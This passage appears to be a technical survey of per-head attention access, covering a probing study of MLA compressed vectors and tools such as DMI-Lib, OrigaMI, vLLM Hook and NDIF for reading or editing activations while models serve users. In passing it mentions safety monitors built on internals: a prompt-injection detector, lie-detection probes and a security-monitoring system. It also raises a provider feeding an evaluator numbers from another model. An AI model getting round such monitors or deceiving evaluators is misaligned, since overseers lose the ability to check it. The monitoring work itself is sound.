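Setting $c$ to zero gives the model a vector it never produces except from a zero input, because RMSNorm fixes the vector's length, apart from the learned multipliers. An average of many compressed vectors is also usually shorter than any real one. Making the edit before the normalisation step avoids the wrong length. Doubling the vector shows whether a hook sits before or after normalisation, because doubling it before has almost no effect on the output. Zeroing $c$ makes the token's values zero, but the position part of the score remains, so the token can still take attention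 away from others.

### A first study of the compressed vector

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, describe their work as the first mechanistic interpretability study of MLA. They trained a model of 114 million parameters with 24 layers of 8 heads and a compressed vector of 128 numbers, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. To find out what $c$ contains, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a vector. At layer 12 the probes reached these accuracies:

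| Property | From the compressed vector | From the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% |
| Position, in 16 bands | 21.7% | 37.2% |

S and colleagues conclude that $c$ holds only content and that the model discards position from it. The first three rows suggest that much of the content survives, although a yes-or-no probe can score highly if few tokens are characters. The claim about position is too strong, because the probe's accuracy was more than three times the 6.25% expected from guessing, and position was hard to read even from the residual stream.

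They also found five induction heads among the 192, all in layer 12, and suggest that the shared vector encourages such heads to form in one layer. They didn't train an ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so they compare their results with older ones from different models. The heads had induction scores of only 0.19–0.25 on short stories. Crosbie and Shutova found scores of up to 0.98, but on repeated random tokens, which test for induction much more directly.

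To estimate which layers matter, S and colleagues added noise to early tokens and measured how much $c$ changed in each layer, giving more weight to cases where the prediction got worse. Layer 15 scored highest, but they acknowledge that this is a correlation. A good next experiment would test causation by restoring the original $c$ in one layer of the disturbed model and checking whether the prediction recovers. This would be simple to do with a hook on the compressed vector, at least on a small model. Repeating the training with other random seeds would show whether layers 12 and 15 are special.

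### Open models that use MLA

Many of the largest open-weight models now use MLA, but few use it in the same plain form as DeepSeek-V3. The list below draws on Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, which covers releases up to late November 2026. The name of the Mistral model comes from Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

| Model | Layers with MLA | Changes that affect access to heads |
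|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 | All 78 | Token selection; 28 layers run twice |
| Tencent Hy4 | All 78 | Token selection; gate |
| Mistral Large 4 | All 72 | Token selection; some layers share stored keys and values |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 24 of 93 | Token selection; gate; no position encoding |
| Successor to Ling 3.0 Flash (560 billion parameters) | 9 of 72 | Gate |

Newer DeepSeek models introduced token selection, in which a small extra network chooses up to about 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. Every other token gets an attention weight of exactly 0.

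In models with a gate, such as Muse Glimmer, the input to the output projection isn't $z$. In GLM-5.4, a hook on one of the repeated layers would run twice per forward pass, with a different attention pattern the second time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's MLA layers have no position encoding, so each head in them should have one fixed query-key matrix, apart from normalisation. However, most of the model's layers use a different kind of attention.

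According to the *release notes* for Transformers, DeepSeek's latest generation, V4, replaces MLA with a combination of local and long-range attention, so code that expects V3's compressed vectors won't work on it unchanged.

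## vLLM and DMI-Lib: per-head access while a model serves users

The methods so far assume a researcher runs the model alone, on texts they chose. Someone who wants to read a head while a model answers real users has to work inside a serving engine such as vLLM. vLLM normally uses fused attention. It also combines many users' requests in each forward pass, replays recorded GPU work without running any Python, and may split a layer's heads across several GPUs.

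*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents DMI-Lib, a library that copies internal values out of a model while the model serves users. It can deliver every head's output with little overhead, but it can't get attention scores or patterns out of a fused kernel.

### Finding one request in a mixed batch

Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) explain in *OrigaMI* that engines such as vLLM build a new batch for every forward pass. The batch is one long tensor with a row for each token, and it can contain prefill and decode tokens from different requests.

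Suppose request A has a prompt of five tokens, while B and C are already generating answers. The first pass has seven rows, with A in rows 0 to 4, B in row 5 and C in row 6. In the next pass A is generating too, so there are three rows, and B has moved to row 1. Code that keeps reading row 1 would get A's second prompt token and then a token from B's answer. An intervention that made the same mistake would change another user's answer.

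A hook therefore has to look up which rows belong to which request before every pass. vLLM-Lens, a plugin from the UK AI Security Institute, reads this from vLLM's records of where each request starts.

vLLM can also reuse the stored keys and values of a prompt's opening, such as a system prompt that many requests share. It doesn't process those tokens again, so their queries and head outputs never exist in the new run. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads each prompt at its last token, which vLLM computes even if the rest comes from the cache. The keys of the earlier tokens are still available, so a researcher can calculate the last token's full row of attention weights. The earlier tokens' rows are missing.

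Reusing cached keys and values can also spread an intervention to other requests. Removing a head in layer 5 changes the keys and values in later layers, and the engine might store these and use them for another user whose prompt has the same opening. Blum and colleagues' system, OrigaMI, doesn't yet support different interventions on requests that share a cached opening. Turning the cache off between requests for an experiment avoids both problems, but the engine then has to process every prompt in full.

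### Why Python hooks stop working

During decode, the GPU often finishes a small kernel before the CPU has launched the next one. Engines avoid this wait with CUDA graphs, which are recordings of all the kernels in a forward pass. vLLM records graphs for a fixed set of batch sizes and replays them. Each replay uses the same tensor shapes and memory addresses as the recording.

During a replay, Python doesn't call the model's modules, so PyTorch hooks don't run. At best, a hook ran once, while vLLM was recording, and saved a value from a dummy input.

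The simple remedy is to turn the recordings off, which is called eager mode in vLLM. This is unrelated to eager attention. The model still uses a fused kernel, so there is still no attention pattern to read. Eager mode is also slow. When Blum and colleagues added a vector to one layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B on A100 GPUs, the average time between tokens rose by 154% with nnsight and 443% with TransformerLens, compared with unmodified vLLM. The same edit inside a CUDA graph added 1.2%.

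The copying must also run on the GPU to work inside a graph. *Language Model Security Modules* replaces a module's forward code with a version that first copies the tensor to a fixed place in GPU memory. vLLM records the copy with the rest of the graph and repeats it in every replay. The system also changes the label under which vLLM stores compiled code, because vLLM might otherwise load an older version without the copy, and the monitor would receive nothing new.

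### Heads on different GPUs

Large models often run with tensor parallelism, which divides each layer among several GPUs. If Qwen3-8B runs on two GPUs, the first holds query heads 0 to 15 and key heads 0 to 3, and the second holds the rest. Query head 20 is then at index 4 on the second GPU, so an edit to index 4 on both GPUs would change heads 4 and 20.

*Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) used this arrangement to study a 35-billion-parameter model on two H100s. Each GPU saved the queries and keys of its own heads, and a script joined the two sets afterwards. Joining them is harder when there are more GPUs than key heads, because vLLM then copies each key head to more than one GPU. For Qwen3-8B on 16 GPUs, joining the saved keys without removing duplicates would give 16 key heads instead of 8.

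The residual stream doesn't have this problem because the GPUs add up their results after each attention layer. They all then hold the same vector, so vLLM-Lens saves it from just one GPU.

### How DMI-Lib copies a tensor

DMI-Lib separates the copying, which has to happen during the forward pass, from the slower work of moving data off the GPU:

1. Before vLLM records its graphs, DMI-Lib inserts hook points at the chosen places in the model. Adding a new one takes two lines of code.
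2. When the GPU reaches a hook point, it copies the tensor into a ring buffer, a fixed block of GPU memory that the library reuses once the old data has left.
3. The GPU then writes a short entry with the copy's location and length.
4. A background thread on the CPU checks for new entries and moves the data to CPU memory in batches, while the GPU carries on with the model.
5. The library matches the data with a list of requests and tokens that it prepared before the pass, and saves the result in a database.

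The original tensor continues through the model unchanged, so DMI-Lib can be used to read activations but not to intervene on them. With tensor parallelism, each GPU has its own buffer and labels its data with its position so the user can reassemble the heads.

The buffer fills if the model produces data faster than the CPU can collect it. By default, DMI-Lib then makes the model wait. A provider who cares more about speed can set DMI-Lib to drop the data from some requests instead. Users can also turn off hook points before a run, which removes their copy operations from the graph.

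Yu and colleagues tested which hook points affect the model's output, using Qwen3-0.6B on vLLM. For attention, they found:

| Quantity | Output in BF16 | Output in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Identical | Identical |
| Head outputs | Identical | Identical |
| Queries and keys | Slightly different | Identical |
| Scores and patterns | No access | No access |

"Identical" here means equal in every bit. DMI-Lib can therefore collect what direct logit attribution needs without changing the model's answers at all.

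It can collect attention patterns only if the model runs with eager attention. In a demonstration, Yu and colleagues collected them from Qwen3-0.6B on a 17-token sentence about John and Mary. They found one head in which repeated names attended to their first occurrence, and another in which every token attended to the first word. The demonstration shows that the data arrives intact, but one sentence isn't enough to establish what either head does.

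### Why reading a tensor can change the result

Copying a tensor can change the result of a calculation in compiled code, though not in uncompiled code. A compiler fuses neighbouring steps into a single kernel, which can keep the numbers between them on the chip in 32 bits. A hook point between two of those steps forces the compiler to split them into separate kernels. The first kernel then writes the tensor to main memory in the model's 16-bit format, so the numbers lose precision.

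Suppose one step produces 1.003 and the next multiplies it by 3. The fused kernel computes 3.009 and stores it as 3.015625, the nearest BF16 number. With a hook point between the steps, the model first rounds 1.003 to 1, because the next BF16 number is 1.0078, and multiplying by 3 then gives exactly 3. In a 32-bit model, the intermediate result has the same precision in memory as on the chip, so the hook point makes no difference.

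Only queries and keys were affected, probably because Qwen3 rescales and then rotates them, which gives the compiler steps to fuse. Values go straight from a matrix multiplication to the attention kernel.

By the same reasoning, a hook on the attention kernel's inputs should be safe, because the queries and keys have to be in main memory anyway. vLLM Hook, an IBM plugin, reads them there. Another option is to leave the hook points on for all users, so that the model with hook points can't differ from the one being served.

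Yu and colleagues' table shows whether the output changed but not by how much. The change is a rounding difference, like the one between eager and fused attention.

### What the copying costs

DMI-Lib's main overhead figures come from Hugging Face's Transformers, not vLLM. Yu and colleagues ran 500 recorded chat requests through Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B on an H100. They placed seven hooks in every layer, or 224 to 280 per model, covering queries, keys, values, the feed-forward layers and the residual stream.

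| Method | Added time | Average |
|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | 0.4–6.8% | 3.6% |
| PyTorch hooks | 34.0–59.8% | 46.9% |
| nnsight | 54.1–71.2% | 62.3% |

The test on vLLM was lighter, copying only the residual stream after each layer. This increased the time per generated token by less than 10% at up to 16 new requests per second. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the time rose from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds. Seven hooks per layer on vLLM would presumably add more time, but the paper doesn't report that test.

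Most of the saving comes from keeping the recorded graphs. When Yu and colleagues replaced the GPU buffer with ordinary Python hooks on Qwen3-1.7B, the time added to decoding rose from 5% to 64%. About 95% of that extra time came from slower computation rather than from moving data.

The buffer also takes memory that the engine could have used for more requests. With a 2 GB buffer, Qwen3-14B could handle 116 requests at once on an 80 GB H100, compared with 124 without DMI-Lib.

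### When the patterns are included

DMI-Lib loses most of its advantage over PyTorch hooks when it has to export everything. In a test of prefill alone, Yu and colleagues turned on all 325 hooks, including the patterns from eager attention. This added 575–726% to the time, depending on buffer size, compared with 807% for PyTorch hooks. A small set of hooks in the same test added 13–32%.

The reason is the amount of data. An H100 can read its own memory at 3.35 TB per second, but the connection to the CPU carries roughly 50 GB per second in practice. For one prompt of 4,096 tokens in Qwen3-8B, in a 16-bit format, exporting data from all 36 layers would take:

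| Quantity | Size | Time to export |
|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | 1.1 GiB | 0.02 s |
| Queries and keys | 1.4 GiB | 0.03 s |
| Attention patterns | 36 GiB | 0.77 s |

The forward pass takes about 0.12 seconds, so the patterns take about six times as long. This ratio is close to the measured slowdown, though partly by luck, since the test may have used a different model and prompt length. A larger buffer only delays when the model has to wait.

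Dropping data from some of the requests reduced the added time from 692% to 56%. That may be fine for a study of average behaviour, but someone investigating one particular conversation would need to have told DMI-Lib in advance to keep its data. The added time is much smaller for short prompts. At 512 tokens, exporting the patterns would take about as long as the forward pass.

It's usually better either to reduce the data before it leaves the GPU or to export the queries and keys and calculate the attention pattern elsewhere. Volodichev and colleagues, for example, reduce the data by calculating statistics inside their kernel.

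### Attention weights from vLLM

vLLM Hook takes the second approach. It saves the queries and keys of the layers that the user lists in a configuration file, and a separate program then calculates the attention weights of the chosen heads. Its prompt-injection detector needs only one row per head, so it saves the query of the last token alone.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, the first token took 10 to 15 times as long to arrive with vLLM Hook as with plain vLLM, even at one request per second. But those tests used version 0, which paused the model while copying data to the CPU and couldn't run inside CUDA graphs. Version 1, from November 2026, copies data into fixed buffers within the graphs by default. Ko and colleagues describe its effect on decode speed as small but don't give a figure.

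Attention weights sometimes take less space than keys. For the last token of a 4,096-token prompt in Qwen3-8B, the weights for all 32 heads take 256 KiB per layer, while the keys take 8 MiB. If a monitor uses only that row, calculating the weights on the GPU and exporting them moves less data. For the full pattern, exporting queries and keys moves less, at 40 MiB per layer compared with 1 GiB for the weights.

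vLLM Hook can also steer a model, but only by changing a whole layer's output. None of the three components in version 1 edits an individual head.

Blum and colleagues instead modified the fused kernel to keep only the weights above a threshold the user sets. As the kernel works through the keys, it saves the score of any key whose share of the attention so far is above the threshold. That share can only fall as more keys arrive, so the kernel never misses a weight that ends up above the threshold. Once the LSE is final, a second kernel calculates the true weights and discards those that have dropped below the threshold.

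Suppose the threshold is 0.2 in the three-key example. After the first tile, keys 1 and 2 have shares of 0.731 and 0.269, so the kernel saves both. Key 3 then arrives with a share of 0.665. The final weights are 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, so the second kernel discards key 2. Since the weights in a row sum to 1, no row can have more than five weights of 0.2 or above, however long the text is.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, this increased the time between tokens by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating the scores after the fused kernel.

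The method suits heads that concentrate on a few tokens, such as induction heads. A head that attends equally to 4,096 tokens gives each a weight of 0.00024, so a threshold of 0.01 would return nothing. The sum of the saved weights shows how much of the row they cover, 91% in the example. It is worth checking this sum before treating a head's list as its pattern.

vLLM (2026) describes a third approach in a post about Glassbox, a plugin from Red Hat. Glassbox lets the normal attention kernel run, then uses the queries and the cached keys to calculate summaries for each head. Some of these describe the table of scores $S = QK^\top$ by its largest singular values, which show whether one dominant pattern accounts for most of the table. Glassbox finds them without building the table, because multiplying $S$ by a vector $v$ takes only two small steps:

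$$S v = Q\,(K^\top v)$$

This shortcut leaves out the causal mask. Nearly half of the table consists of scores between a token and later tokens, which the model never uses but which still affect the singular values. Glassbox's other summaries work on the weights after softmax and need more computation. Its developers haven't yet published its overhead or tested whether the summaries predict failures. They are considering running it beside the serving model instead of inside it.

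### vLLM-Lens and nnsight

vLLM-Lens is faster than the usual research tools but gives no access to heads. Its developers generated 1,000 answers with OPT-30B, an older Meta model, on one GPU, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times as fast as Transformers and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens, and about 20% slower than vLLM with no data collection. They had tuned it on the same computers they used for the test, which may have favoured it.

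It also works on models as large as Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Running three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with that model took under five minutes. But the tool reads and edits only the residual stream, where the outputs of all heads are already added together. A researcher could use it to choose which layer to study and would then need another tool to find the head.

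nnsight is more flexible, because the user can reach any module. Its developers rebuilt its vLLM support in December 2025 and added tensor parallelism, according to nnsight's release notes. In the vLLM-Lens test, version 0.6.3 of nnsight on vLLM took 10.6 times as long as vLLM-Lens. A later development version was equally fast on one GPU but 1.9 times slower on four. nnsight has since reached version 0.8.4, so these figures may be out of date.

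On vLLM, as on Transformers, nnsight can remove a head but can't read the pattern inside a fused kernel.

### Remote access through NDIF

Researchers who can't run a large model themselves may be able to use one hosted by the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps open-weight models loaded on its own GPUs and lets many researchers share them. The user writes an nnsight experiment as usual and adds `remote=True`. NDIF runs the code on the servers that host the model and sends back whatever the user has saved. *NNsight and NDIF* describes how the service splits the weights of very large models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, over several GPUs and collects the results from all of them.

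Users can request or change module inputs and outputs, including a head's slice before the output projection. Whether they can read an attention pattern depends on which attention implementation NDIF loaded the model with. According to NNsight's guide, nnsight passes this setting to Transformers when the model is loaded. NDIF has already loaded the model, so a user probably can't change the setting for one experiment. NDIF's project page doesn't specify which implementation it uses.

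For a model that runs on the Transformers library, a researcher can check whether the attention module returns attention weights. If it doesn't, the researcher has to calculate them from the queries and keys.

It's best to do this calculation on NDIF's servers, since the user's code runs there anyway. Downloading the attention patterns from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B for a 4,096-token text would take about 50 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The queries and keys of one head take up 2 MiB, which would download in a fraction of a second. Induction scores for all 1,152 heads total a few kilobytes.

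### What a provider could offer an outside evaluator

A company could use the same techniques to give an evaluator access to a closed model. Some of the evaluator's requests could run on the model that serves customers, and others would need a separate, slower copy.

| Request | Where it could run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Values and head outputs | Serving model | Copying them leaves the output unchanged |
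| Removing a head | Serving model | The edit can be part of the recorded graph |
| Attention weights for a few tokens | Serving model | Queries and cached keys are enough |
| All weights above a threshold | Serving model with a modified kernel | About 5% slower in one test |
| Full patterns on long texts | Separate copy | Too much data to export |
| Edits to one head's scores | Separate copy | These need a different attention kernel |
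| Gradients | Separate copy | Serving engines run only the forward pass |

OrigaMI shows that interventions needn't slow a serving model much. It allows edits just before the output projection, where each head's output is still separate. Across nine monitoring and steering tools and four models, it reduced tokens processed per second by an average of 1.8%. Each request can use its own set of tools, so an evaluator's edit wouldn't affect customers' requests in the same batch.

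Security is a stronger reason for a separate copy. Every batch contains other people's conversations, and code with access to the whole tensor can read all of them. Blum and colleagues acknowledge that OrigaMI doesn't strictly isolate the memory of different tools. A company could reasonably offer a fixed list of measurements on the serving model and let evaluators run their own code only on a copy that handles no customer data.

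To study a real conversation on the copy, the evaluator needs the conversation's exact tokens, which the copy can process in a single pass. The copy should have the same weights as the serving model, in the same number format, which is often 8-bit to save memory. The evaluator can check this by comparing some head outputs from the serving model with the copy's. Differences too large to come from rounding suggest that the copy is a different model.

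An evaluator with access to queries, keys and values can also check recomputed attention weights against the head outputs, as with a model they run themselves. A company could still deceive the evaluator by supplying a consistent set of numbers from another model, but the check would catch mistakes such as a missing mask or the wrong head.
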